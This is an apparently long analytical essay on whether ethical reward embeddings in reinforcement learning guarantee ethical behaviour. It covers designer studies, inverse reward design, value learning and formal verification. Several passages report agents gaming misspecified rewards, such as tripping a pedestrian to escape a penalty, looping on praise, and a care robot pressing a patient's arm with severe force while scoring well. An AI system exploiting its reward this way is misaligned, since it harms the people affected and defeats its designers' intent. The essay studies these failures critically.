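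The embedding would preserve other errors. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of the outcomes that matter. One penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. If a designer wrote that penalty as a norm, a car that stayed in its lane in that situation would count as ethical under the theorem. The review also warns about missing attributes, such as passenger comfort, which the car will ignore.

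Eight teams that had designed rewards for self-driving cars answered a question about how they did it, and all eight had adjusted the rewards by trial and error. These were research projects from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how companies now design rewards for cars on the road. But in a later survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 expert practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

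### Newer studies of designers with help

Since then, researchers have tried giving designers feedback on a reward before any training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank some episodes from best to worst, rank the same episodes by their return, and measure the agreement. If P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the score without ties is

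(P − Q) ÷ (P + Q)

The measure runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It doesn't need a true reward to compare with, so designers could also use it for ethical rewards.

In the 2021 Civility Game at a weight of 0.71, the combined returns are 2.29 for the Ethical policy, 2.27 for the Regimented one and −2.43 for the Unethical one. Most people would rank them in the same order, which gives a score of 1. An agent that makes the other agent trip over the garbage a step later escapes the penalty and has a return of 4.67. People would rank it near the bottom. If they put it just above hitting, two of the six pairs disagree and the score drops to 0.33. The test detects this mismatch only if someone includes an episode with tripping. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied episodes from agents trained on different rewards, which might include one by chance. Including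 the certified policy itself would be more reliable.

They tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Given only the rewards, participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent of them did no better than guessing. With the score, they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time. However, the "expert" ranking they received came from the task's own measure of success, so the study did not test cases where it is unclear what the expert wants.

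*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up in which another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, themselves set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. They saw 15 judgements by one of the researchers, who had compared pairs of landings by eye. Five participants worked with the return of each landing, and six also got the agreement score. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad 20 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the second group.

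The groups are very small, and the result barely reaches statistical significance. The 20 per cent figure, with its standard error of 0.20, is what would result if one participant's reward always worked and the other four participants' rewards never did. Even with help, participants changed their weights 44 times on average. They also had only the easier half of the job, setting the weights, because the researchers supplied the eight features and assumed that the list was complete. An ethical MDP can correct many wrong weights but can't supply a missing feature, and neither study tested whether people notice when one is missing.

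Designers now also use language models, which write a reward as a program and revise it based on how the trained agent performs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared six such methods on simulated robots. It reports that these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones, but that later revisions mostly adjust coefficients and seldom change the structure of the reward. This suggests that revision may not add what the first version left out.

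Two of the authors then watched and rated the robots. On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own hand-written reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To show that the benchmark was at fault, the authors wrote two policies by hand that hop facing backwards or rock in place, and both earned a comparable reward. In another test, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

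Ratings from two people who are also authors are weak evidence, and an odd gait is not a moral failing. The case of the patient's arm does bear on ethics, because a norm against hurting the patient would be among the first that a careful designer wrote down. The benchmark's hand-written reward allowed a high score without meeting that norm.

### Judging agents by somebody else's labels

The circularity disappears if researchers judge the agent by labels that played no part in its reward. Jiminy Cricket, released in 2021 by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, is one of two sets of text games with such labels. It contains 25 old text adventures in which the researchers labelled each morally significant action as good or bad and recorded how serious it was and whom it affected. The games' own scores often reward theft or violence. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a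 language model trained on everyday moral judgements, which marks down actions that it rates as wrong. Agents with the conscience did less harm according to the labels and scored about as well as agents without it. But agents at the time got only a small way into the games, so they had little score to lose.

In 2023, Alexander Pan, Jun Shern Chan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games labelled for harms such as deception and injury, and for power-seeking. A language model wrote the labels, after the researchers checked that it labelled better than the average human annotator. The researchers found some tension between scoring well in the games and behaving ethically. Steering the agents with instructions or an artificial conscience reduced the harm but often lowered their scores.

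Neither project tested a hand-written ethical reward of the kind the 2022 recipe produces. The conscience is a learned model, and nobody proved anything about the agent's best policy. The games could still be used for such a test if the person writing the norms and praise doesn't see the labels. Vishwanath and colleagues, whose review includes the MACHIAVELLI paper, still call systematic testing of ethical agents an open problem.

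Independent labels can also be wrong. Annotators work from written categories, and if those omit littering, annotators who follow them will not mark an agent's littering as a violation. A second author helps because two people seldom forget exactly the same things, but people from the same laboratory may forget nearly the same things.

### What a proper test would need

In a proper test with the Civility Game, a number of people would each turn a description of civility in ordinary words into norms and scores. One reward written by the method's inventors is little evidence of what other people would write. Booth and colleagues tested 30 participants on a task with four numbers and found that about half went wrong.

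The researchers would then compute the certified policy exactly, which is possible in a world this small, so any misbehaviour by the agent would come from the specification rather than the learning. They should also check whether several policies tie for the best return, because an agent may learn any of them.

Judges who haven't seen the rewards would watch the certified agent on streets that the reward writers didn't know about, such as one without a bin, one with a schoolbag on the path or one with a child in the way. The drop from 83 to 47 per cent between layouts of Hungry Thirsty shows why one street isn't enough. A specification that fails on one street in ten has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten randomly chosen streets (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and a 4 per cent chance of passing thirty.

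The judges also need to see what matters. In the robot study, human ratings of whether the task was done had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple arm movements, but only 0.36 on the care tasks, where success depends on things like contact force that a video doesn't show. The two raters also disagreed with each other, more about whether a robot had done its task naturally (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether it had done it at all (0.83). Judgements of civility are probably closer to judgements of naturalness. A test should report how much the judges disagree, because no reward can satisfy them all when half approve and half object.

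Finally, the agent needs to be compared with a strong alternative, using the same judges and the same streets. The alternative could be an agent trained on rules in a richer logic, like Neufeld's, or on norms learned from people. None of this has to cost much at the scale of the Civility Game. Booth and colleagues paid their participants $40 for the hour, or $1,200 for all 30, plus a $10 bonus for the ten best.

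## Can a guarantee hold when the ethical reward is uncertain or learned?

The guarantee holds only if the ethical reward is correct, and the experiments with human designers suggest that people often won't write a correct one. There is a bound on how much a small error in the reward can worsen behaviour, but it is too loose to be useful for ethical rewards. Other methods treat the written reward as uncertain, or learn the reward from people.

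### A bound on the ethical loss

Suppose the specified ethical reward differs from the intended one by at most ε at every step. For any policy, the specified and intended ethical returns then differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε ÷ (1 − γ)

Let S be the policy that is best for the specified reward and T the one that is best for the intended reward. Then

intended return of S ≥ specified return of S − ε ÷ (1 − γ)

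specified return of S ≥ specified return of T

specified return of T ≥ intended return of T − ε ÷ (1 − γ)

Together these show that S loses at most 2ε ÷ (1 − γ) of the intended ethical return. The ethical weight doesn't appear in this formula, so raising it doesn't improve the bound.

If the designer has missed one norm with a penalty of 1, then ε = 1, and with a discount factor of 0.7 the bound is 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7. The best policy in the 2022 table of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues has an ethical return of 0.24. An agent that broke a norm at every step forever would have a return of −3.3, and the bound allows a return nearly twice as bad.

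The bound is loose because it must hold in every environment, including some that reach it. Suppose an agent chooses between helping and idling at every step, and helping has a true reward 2ε higher. If the specified reward is ε too low for helping and ε too high for idling, the two actions receive the same specified reward. The agent may then idle forever, which loses exactly 2ε ÷ (1 − γ) in true discounted reward.

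The designer could rule out the Unethical policy in the 2022 table, which trails the best one by 0.74, only if every reward were right to within 0.11. Ruling out the Regimented policy, which trails by 0.12, would require errors below 0.018. The scores run from −1 to 1, and people probably can't judge civility that finely.

The bound is tighter when the specified reward only omits a norm, because the specified reward is then never too low. The loss is at most the discounted number of times that the certified agent breaks the missing norm. If the agent can break it only once, the loss is at most 1. But a designer who could count these violations would already know the norm and could include it in the reward.

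### Bounded loss and broken norms

Even a tight bound on the return would be weaker than the original guarantee. Suppose the designer could show that the agent loses at most 0.01 in intended ethical return. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a penalty of 1, the agent could still hit somebody on the first step in one walk out of a hundred, or on the fourteenth step of every walk, since 0.7¹³ is about 0.0097.

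In the ethical return, extra praise can also offset a violation, but the strict 2022 definition requires a normative return of exactly 0.

A guarantee of no violations can still hold despite some errors in the ethical reward. If the norms are right and only the praise scores are wrong, the certified agent breaks no norm, as long as an ethical policy exists for the specified reward. The errors then affect which good deeds it does.

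### Covering several candidate rewards

A designer who is unsure which of a few ethical rewards to use can add them together and apply the 2021 theorem to the sum, provided one policy is ethical under all of them. Any policy that maximises the sum then also maximises each reward, so some weight on the sum makes every optimal policy ethical under every candidate. The designer can check whether the candidates share an ethical policy by applying the test for the existence condition to all of them at once.

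A guarantee that covers every candidate norm requires the agent to follow the strictest one. Suppose the designer of the Civility Game isn't sure whether civility forbids leaving garbage at the side of the path. On a street with a bin, the Ethical policy satisfies both versions of the norm, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. On a street without a bin, an agent that is able to stand still can satisfy both versions only by never moving the garbage, so the certified agent would stand there forever.

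Praiseworthy behaviour is harder to guarantee. If one candidate reward scores binning litter at 1 and carrying a suitcase at 0.6, another reverses the scores, and the robot has time for only one task, then no policy is ethical under both rewards. The method also fails if the intended reward isn't among the candidates.

### Reading the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write a reward with particular training situations in mind, so an agent should treat the reward as evidence about what they wanted in those situations. Their method uses the written reward and the training environment to infer how probable various intended rewards are, without asking the designer to list candidates. The agent then plans cautiously in new environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this can reduce the side effects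 of a badly specified reward and mitigate reward hacking.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the intended reward and picks, from a set of possible written rewards, one that leads to approximately the best behaviour in the training environment. It also assumes that the agent knows this set, knows what policy each reward in it would produce, and has a *prior*, a probability for each possible intended reward before it sees the written one.

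To see how the inference works, suppose the agent thinks the designer is equally likely to mind littering or not, and the written reward contains no norm against it.

- **Training street with a bin.** The written reward leads the agent to use the bin, which is right in either case. The missing norm is therefore no evidence, and the probability that the designer minds stays at one half.
- **Training street without a bin.** The written reward leads the agent to leave the garbage lying around, which is right only if the designer doesn't mind. If designers are nine times as likely to write a reward that works in training as one that doesn't, the probability that this designer minds falls to one in ten.

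An omission counts as permission only if the designer would have noticed the consequences in training. This rule is more sensible than permitting or prohibiting everything unlisted.

It also helps in the example of the child standing beside the bin. No child appeared in training, so the written reward provides no evidence about hitting one, and the agent's belief about it depends on the prior. Let p be the probability that hitting the child is as bad as using the bin is good. Using the bin at once has an expected ethical return of 2.4 − 2.4p, while waiting one step has 1.68, so at a large ethical weight the agent waits if p is above 0.3. A fully cautious agent, which plans for the worst reward it considers possible, waits whenever p is above zero.

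The method's guarantee depends on its assumptions, including that the designer's reward works in training. In the Hungry Thirsty study by Booth and colleagues, 17 per cent of the rewards were wrong even in the easiest layout of the grid, so roughly one designer in six would have given the agent a faulty reward to draw inferences from. The agent also needs a feature for "hitting a child" in its model before it can give that a probability, so unforeseen states are still a problem. A very cautious agent might also do nothing in a street full of unfamiliar things.

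### Planning with several moral theories

A designer may be unsure which moral theory is right, as well as unsure about particular norms. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman proposed a method for this in 2021, in which each theory gets a limited budget of votes on the agent's actions. The designer also assigns each theory a credence, or degree of belief that it is correct.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) replaces the credences with a ranking in which theories can tie. A tie means the designer has no preference between the theories or doesn't know which is right. The planner uses a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, which judges a decision by imagining how it would look afterwards, given what the agent could have known when it decided.

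In one example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to take it. In a small version of the problem, Hal's next delivery is two hours away, and without insulin he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour. If he steals, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, 15 per cent that only Hal dies, 15 per cent that only Carla dies and 10 per cent that both die. Each death counts as −10.

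Waiting for both hours has an expected score of −8.4, because Hal has an 84 per cent chance of dying. Stealing has an expected score of −5. For each possible outcome of a policy, the planner records an objection if another policy could have led to a better outcome and was expected to do better. When it compares just these two policies on the number of deaths, it records an objection to waiting whenever Hal dies, since he could have stolen the insulin and both might have lived. It never records an objection to stealing, even if both die, because waiting was expected to be worse. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the sum of its objections, each weighted by the probability of the outcome. This is 0.84 for waiting and 0 for stealing. The planner picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

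Every outcome of the theft would violate a theory that forbids all stealing. Hal waits if this theory ranks above the one that counts deaths, and steals if it ranks below.

In the experiments, Kolker and colleagues used a longer version with a delivery after 200 minutes and scored Hal's and Carla's wellbeing as two separate theories.

| Theories and ranking | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
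| Hal's and Carla's wellbeing tied | Steals | 0.109 |
| Hal's wellbeing first | Steals | 0 |
| Carla's wellbeing first | Waits | 0 |
| Both tied, with a tied ban on stealing | Steals | 0.237 |

Non-acceptability is 0 under both strict rankings, even though Hal acts in opposite ways under them, so a perfect score shows only that the policy fits the ranking. In the last row, one theory bans stealing absolutely, but the planner still chooses theft because that theory is ranked equally with the others. This would worry a designer who thinks of the ban as a norm.

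The planner always returns the least objectionable policy it can find, even in a dilemma, and the score measures how serious the dilemma is. The published ethical-embedding algorithms give no such warning when the existence condition fails. But the planner still requires the designer to supply the theories, their ranking and the probabilities of the outcomes. The method evaluates only final outcomes, whereas Hansson would consider the whole course of events.

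Kolker and colleagues also encountered the praise loop, which they call a positive moral loop. In their example, an automated investment manager donates to charity until the business is bankrupt. They add a budget that limits the expected cost of a policy, so the manager can donate for a while but must keep enough to reach its goal. The designer has to choose this budget too. Running times were below 80 milliseconds, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. They expect the time to grow exponentially and recommend the algorithm for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

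### Can behaviour reveal a norm?

If designers can't write the ethical reward reliably, an agent might learn it from people. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by watching what people do and looking for a reward that would explain it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise the turn towards this method as a way to guarantee ethical AI. They argue that a system has to represent norms explicitly to coordinate and reason morally with people. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues summarise the objection as being that the method can't infer that there are norms the agent has to follow.

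The Civility Game shows how strong this objection is. Suppose somebody in the left agent's position always waits for the other person to pass. With the 2021 rewards, waiting earns 4.67 − 2.27 = 2.4 points less than throwing the garbage, so an observer can conclude that the person would give up at least 2.4 points to avoid hitting anybody. But a 3-point penalty and an absolute prohibition would both lead to this behaviour. They differ only when hitting somebody would gain more than 3 points, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching the same street for longer.

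*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so researchers have to add criteria to choose between them. None of the criteria it lists, such as matching how often the expert encounters certain features, is about whether the expert was following a norm.

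Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept much of the objection. In their 2022 method, they answer it by giving up on learning the norms and instead writing them by hand into the reward. Arnold and colleagues also proposed using hand-written norms, but their agent maximises its reward while satisfying separate norms written in logic.

Another reply is to ask people questions as well as observe them. A designer can show someone two courses of events, including ones that person would never choose, and ask which is more civil. Somebody who would never hit another person to save an hour can still say that doing so would be wrong. The answers can cover more temptations than observed behaviour does, but they can't show that a norm holds against every temptation.

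### Norms that all the demonstrators follow

*MORAL* presents a method for finding norms that several people share. The method learns one reward from each expert's demonstrations. It then shows one person pairs of episodes, asks which is better, and uses the answers to estimate a weight for each learned reward. The agent trains on the weighted sum, to which the designer can add a hand-written reward for the task.

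One of the two tests puts an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The hand-written reward covers only time spent at the extinguisher. The method learned a reward for rescuing people from 50 demonstrations and a weight from 25 comparisons. The trained agent rescued 5.76 of the six people on average and scored about 40 on the fire. An agent that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons rescued 5.62 people but scored only about 12 on the fire. The test favoured the first agent, because the second had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward, which it couldn't easily use.

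The other test is closer to ethics. A delivery agent on a 16-by-16 grid can also help people and clean dirty tiles, and it may break vases by walking into them. One expert demonstrated helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided the vases. The agents received no penalty for breaking vases, but some of the trained agents avoided them because both experts had.

The agents broke more vases as the weight on deliveries increased, because the hand-written delivery reward ignored vases. Other rewards in the sum can therefore outweigh a norm learned this way. The ethical embedding could fix this by computing a large enough weight for the learned reward, provided the environment is small enough. The theorem would then guarantee ethical behaviour only by the standard that the experts' demonstrations had conveyed.

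To check whether a malicious person could undo the norm, the researchers gave answers that always preferred the episode with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both learned rewards favoured avoiding them and no weighting could reverse that. However, this test left out the delivery reward, and the researchers point out that the protection holds only if every learned reward leads to safe behaviour, so one careless expert could be enough to remove it.

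All the demonstrations and answers came from programs. When a tenth of the answers were random, the agents matched the intended priorities much less closely. Training a new agent on the learned rewards also lowered performance, which suggests that those rewards work mainly in situations similar to those where they were learned.

### Learning what a society values

People may agree on what safety means and still disagree about how much comfort they would give up for it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) separates the two questions. Its method learns one reward for each moral value, which represents what that value means in a given environment. It also groups people with similar priorities and learns a set of weights for each group, called the group's *value system*.

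The method has each person compare pairs of episodes, once for each moral value and once overall. Someone might judge the first episode safer, the second more comfortable and the first better overall. The program adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the answers, moves each person to the group that fits best and repeats. Meanwhile, it trains a policy for each group and collects more comparisons of episodes that these policies produce.

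Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulations. In one, a firefighter with 5 possible actions in 400 states balances professionalism against proximity, defined here as saving lives at all costs. The other is the autonomous car that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used for ranked moral values, with achievement, safety and comfort as the values. Programs stood in for people. The first simulation had 15 of them with 5 different sets of priorities, and the second had 28 with 14.

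For the firefighter, the learned rewards agreed with the simulated people on 97 per cent of unseen comparisons for professionalism and 95 per cent for proximity. For the car, they agreed on 89 per cent for achievement, 88 per cent for safety and 75 per cent for comfort. The method found four or five groups in the firefighter simulation and four to six in the car simulation, which actually had 14 sets of priorities.

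These are good results for a difficult problem, but they wouldn't satisfy the first premise of the guarantee. If a designer embedded the learned safety reward, the proof would apply to a reward whose rankings differ from those of the people it was learned from on almost one in eight pairs of episodes.

The method also assumes a near-consensus on what each moral value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is realistic in many fields and mention medicine. All the programs in their simulations share exactly the same meaning, so the tests can't show what happens when people disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of a town thinks leaving garbage at the side of the path is uncivil and 40 per cent thinks it is fine. On pairs of episodes that differ only in this, no single reward can agree with more than 60 per cent of the answers. The method would sort people by how much they care about civility,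 not by what they mean by it, so at best one meaning would represent the whole town. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest individual meanings as future work.

Absolute norms are a problem here as well. Each value system is a set of positive weights, so in principle enough comfort can make up for some danger. In a finite environment, a large enough weight on safety would prevent this, by the same reasoning as in the 2021 proof. But the learned weight depends on the comparisons people saw, so it may be only large enough to outweigh the gains in comfort in those comparisons.

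### Good agreement and bad policies

The firefighter results also show that a learned reward can pass its test and still produce a useless agent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared their method with one that collected all its comparisons before training the agent, and with an earlier method that also collected comparisons during training but didn't look for groups.

| Method | Agreement on professionalism | Agreement on proximity | Largest shortfall of the learned policies |
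|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons before training | 86% | 86% | 46.7 |
| Earlier method, comparisons during training | 86% | 92% | 1.24 |
| New method, comparisons during training | 97% | 95% | 0.17 |

The shortfall measures how much worse the learned policies are than the best ones, for the priorities where the gap is widest. The best policies collect between about 4 and 7.5 on each moral value, so a shortfall of 46.7 is a complete failure. The first two methods have the same agreement on professionalism and differ by only six points on proximity, yet one produced policies that work fairly well and the other didn't.

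The first method was accurate on the kind of episodes it had seen, but a learning agent looks for the episodes with the highest reward, which may be of a different kind. Suppose a learned ethical reward is correct for all but one of 4,800 state-action pairs, and gives 1 instead of 0 for standing in a certain corner. The average error is about 0.0002, which would look excellent in any test on random episodes. But an agent can collect 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, by staying in that corner. Even from seven steps away, going there gives more than the 0.24 that the Ethical policy earns with the bin. The error bound uses the largest error, which is 1 here, so it is as useless as before.

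Asking people about the agent's own episodes during training addresses this directly, because they soon see the agent standing in the corner. This still relies on people noticing the problem, much like the regular revision of a proxy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. Even with such questions, only 47 per cent of the new method's group policies in the firefighter simulation were exactly among the best ones. The method also needs many answers, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that it would have to work with fewer in real applications.

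### Errors removed and inputs to trust

Each of these methods can correct some mistakes in a hand-written reward, but each depends on something new being right.

| Approach | Errors it can remove | What the designer must trust instead |
|---|---|---|
| Covering several candidates | Choosing the wrong one from a list | That the intended reward is on the list |
| Inverse reward design | Omissions that had no effect in training | That the reward worked in training, and the prior |
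| Planning with several theories | Committing to one moral theory too early | The ranking of theories and the outcome probabilities |
| Learning from demonstrations | Norms that everybody follows but nobody wrote down | The demonstrators, and the range of situations they faced |
| Learning from comparisons | Wrong scores and wrong priorities | A shared meaning for each moral value, and comparisons that cover what the agent will do |

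Only the first of these keeps a proof that the agent breaks no norm, and only when a single policy satisfies every candidate. A designer can still combine written norms with learned praise, but simply adding the praise to the 2022 method would be risky. A learned reward tends to give small amounts to many actions, and if a violation earned slightly more praise, there would be no ethical policy. The 2026 extension for ranked moral values avoids this by letting the designer put the hand-written norms first, the learned praise second and the agent's task last.

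By the theorem for ranked values, the certified agent then has the best attainable normative return, however wrong the learned praise is. If some policy breaks no written norm, the certified agent breaks none. Bad praise can still make it do the wrong good deeds or do nothing, but can't make it hit anybody if a norm forbids that. Arnold and colleagues recommended a similar approach, with explicit norms alongside a learned part.

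The arrangement keeps the other premises of the guarantee. The weights also depend on the learned praise, so the designer has to recompute them whenever the praise changes. In a large environment this can take hours, which is too slow to repeat after every batch of answers, so the designer would have to finish learning the praise before computing the weights.

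## Does the framework solve the specification problem or move it?

Even if hand-written norms rank above learned praise, someone has to write the norms. Every version of the ethical MDP needs an ethical input like this, so a critic can say that the framework moves the problem of specifying ethics to whoever supplies the input. A defender can accept this but argue that the problem is easier to handle once it has been moved.

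### The case that the problem has only moved

A designer who trains an agent only on its task has to worry about how it will behave. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that the agent's behaviour would be right relative to the ethical reward, so the designer could worry about the reward instead. Their 2022 method derives the reward from norms and praise scores, which can also be wrong. At the end of that paper, they proposed handling several moral values with a ranking fixed in advance. Their later work does this, so the designer must also get the ranking right. If the reward is learned from people, the designer has to trust those people and the questions they answered.

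The proofs add no ethical information, so even the inverted version of civility, which praises throwing garbage at people, satisfies the 2022 theorems. Whatever makes the final behaviour good must come from the designer.

Writing a correct input may also take as much foresight as judging the behaviour directly. To see that a score for binning garbage is risky, the designer has to realise that an agent might take the garbage out again. To see that a norm against using the cycle lane is risky, the designer has to think of the clinic's waiting room. Designers write general norms partly to avoid thinking through particular situations like these.

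A proof might even make things worse, because someone who has one may watch the agent less closely than someone who tunes a reward by trial and error and expects surprises. This is a guess, but a plausible one.

### The case that the move helps

The embedding removes one source of error. The 2021 paper cites a warning by Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2018) that when a designer adds weighted rewards together, their relative scale heavily influences what the agent learns. If the operator of the 2021 Civility Game multiplied the task reward by ten, the old ethical weight would be too small and the agent would throw garbage at people, even though what counts as civil hadn't changed. The algorithm would raise the weight tenfold and the agent would use the bin again, without anyone having to see a person get hurt to notice the problem.

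A specification is also much shorter than a policy. Civility in the 2022 paper consists of one prohibition and two scores, while a policy for the same game assigns an action to every state. People who would never read a policy can read the specification and object to it. A resident could point out that it doesn't mention littering, which someone watching the agent might not discover until the agent worked on a street without a bin.

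A specification can also be reused. The 2022 definition attaches norms and scores to actions, not locations, so one definition of civility can serve every street where the agent has the same actions. A city with robots on a hundred streets could add a norm against littering to one list, and a computer could recompute the weight for each street.

Finally, the two steps make it easier to find the cause of a failure. If an agent with a hand-tuned reward hits somebody, the cause could be the norm, the weight or the training. A designer who computes the weight can rule out the weight as a cause, as long as the theorem's other premises hold. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues complained that most earlier work on learning ethics from people treated reward specification as the whole problem of alignment.

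The gain on scale is proven. The other gains depend on how well people can judge a specification by reading it and on whether recomputing the weight is practical.

### Gabriel's two parts of alignment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel separates the normative question of which values or principles people should build into machines from the technical question of how to build them in so that the machines reliably act on them. He doubts that anyone can answer the two independently, partly because the method of building an agent may limit which values it can have. For example, reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so it may suit moral theories based on maximising some quantity more than theories based on duties and rights.

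He also thinks people disagree too much about morality for the aim to be finding the true moral theory. He looks instead for principles they could accept as fair despite their disagreements. He considers human rights and other principles that different moral traditions already share, principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and voting.

In their 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use Gabriel's division of labour but leave out his doubts about it. They want a definition of a moral value that can be compatible with virtue ethics, consequentialism and duty ethics, which they regard as complementary. If their definition is neutral between them, the division works, because philosophers can fill in the norms and scores and engineers can do the rest.

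The definition is not neutral between ethical theories. It suits a believer in absolute duties best, because she can write her duties as norms, and a large enough weight puts them ahead of the task. But when no ethical policy exists, the agent may violate a norm to earn more praise, which she rejects.

A utilitarian would have more trouble with the framework, because he judges actions by their results, while the definition gives each action a single score wherever the agent performs it. He would also reject the separation of the task from ethics. If the package contains insulin, fast delivery is a moral matter, yet the framework puts speed in the individual reward, which is used only to choose between policies that are already ethical.

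Virtue ethicists care about character and motives, but the definition includes neither. It can only describe agents that act for reward, such as one that bins garbage to collect it.

In designing other parts of the framework, engineers also answered Gabriel's normative question. They gave every violation the same penalty, always put the agent's task last, and left genuine dilemmas out of the definition, so Gabriel's doubts seem justified. Any format would involve some choices like these, and later versions have changed a few of them. In the extension for ranked moral values, for example, the designer can put the task anywhere except first. The labour can still be divided into a technical half and a normative half, as long as nobody concludes that the technical half contains no ethics.

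### Proofs about computer programs

Computer scientists have argued about a similar question in *program verification* since the 1970s. Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Such a proof has the same limit as the ethical guarantee, because a program can meet a bad specification perfectly.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs about programs would never earn the trust that mathematical proofs earn. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, explain it to each other, use the result and find mistakes. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would do this for them. They also pointed out that requirements are informal and programs are formal, so getting from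 one to the other must involve an informal step.

James Fetzer objected on different grounds in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish facts about a program as a mathematical object, but it cannot settle what happens when the program runs on a physical machine, which is an empirical question.

Both objections apply to the ethical MDP. The informal step is translating "be civil" into a list of norms and scores, and Fetzer's gap is between the finite model and the real street. The complaint about unreadable proofs mostly doesn't apply. The proof of the 2021 theorem is short and covers every finite environment that meets its condition, so mathematicians need to check it only once. Far fewer people will ever check a particular list of norms than will check the proof.

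Later experience with verified software partly supports both sides. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code for a machine, on randomly generated code and reported more than 325 bugs to developers. One compiler, CompCert, came with a proof of correctness for most of its parts. They found errors in parts that the proof didn't cover, but none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler.

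In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues report 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. They trace the bugs to false assumptions behind the proofs.

In both cases the proofs seem to have removed errors from the parts they covered, and the remaining errors were in the proofs' assumptions. Most people would call this progress for software. The ethical MDP would probably have a similar effect, since it removes errors in the weight but leaves those in the norms, the scores and the model.

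Ethics differs from software in two relevant ways. First, it has no agreed client. A compiler has a published language standard, and its writers and users broadly want the same thing. The company that orders a delivery robot isn't the pedestrian the robot might hit, and pedestrians disagree with each other about litter.

An ethical specification also has no acceptance test. A client can run a program on cases with known answers before paying for it, but nobody knows the correct answer when a robot has to choose between binning litter and carrying a suitcase. The share of a town that approves of the robot's choice doesn't measure how correct the specification is.

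These differences are matters of degree. Software clients also disagree and change their minds, and nearly everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't hit people. The comparison with software holds fairly well for a short list of such prohibitions. It is weakest for praise scores and rankings of moral values, where people disagree most.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) revives the idea of proving things about AI systems on a larger scale. The approaches it describes have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. When certainty isn't available, the proof may bound the probability of harm. Skalse has also worked on reward hacking,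 and another coauthor, Stuart Russell, made the argument about moral dilemmas that the Barcelona group uses.

The ethical MDP is a small example of the same idea, with the MDP as the world model and the norms and scores as the specification. The two differ in the verifier, because the Barcelona theorem is about optimal policies, not the agent that was actually trained.

In a small environment, a designer could add this missing check by solving exactly for the normative returns from all the states, which for a fixed policy satisfy one linear equation per state. If the returns are all 0, the trained agent never breaks a written norm in the model, whether or not it learned an optimal policy. This works even if the policy is a neural network, since the designer can compute the network's action in each state. A network that chooses at random passes only if it gives every prohibited action zero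 probability. For norms, the check removes one of the guarantee's four premises.

A safety specification is also less demanding than an ethical reward. It only rules out unacceptable effects, whereas an ethical policy must also collect as much praise as possible. The requirement to maximise praise causes the praise loop, so a designer who wanted the strongest case for a guarantee would probably drop that requirement and prove only that the agent breaks no norm.

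Critics of guaranteed safe AI have mostly attacked the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Nobody has a model of the human body or society detailed enough to prove that an action is harmless, and nobody can fully measure the starting conditions. Fetzer made a similar objection in 1988.

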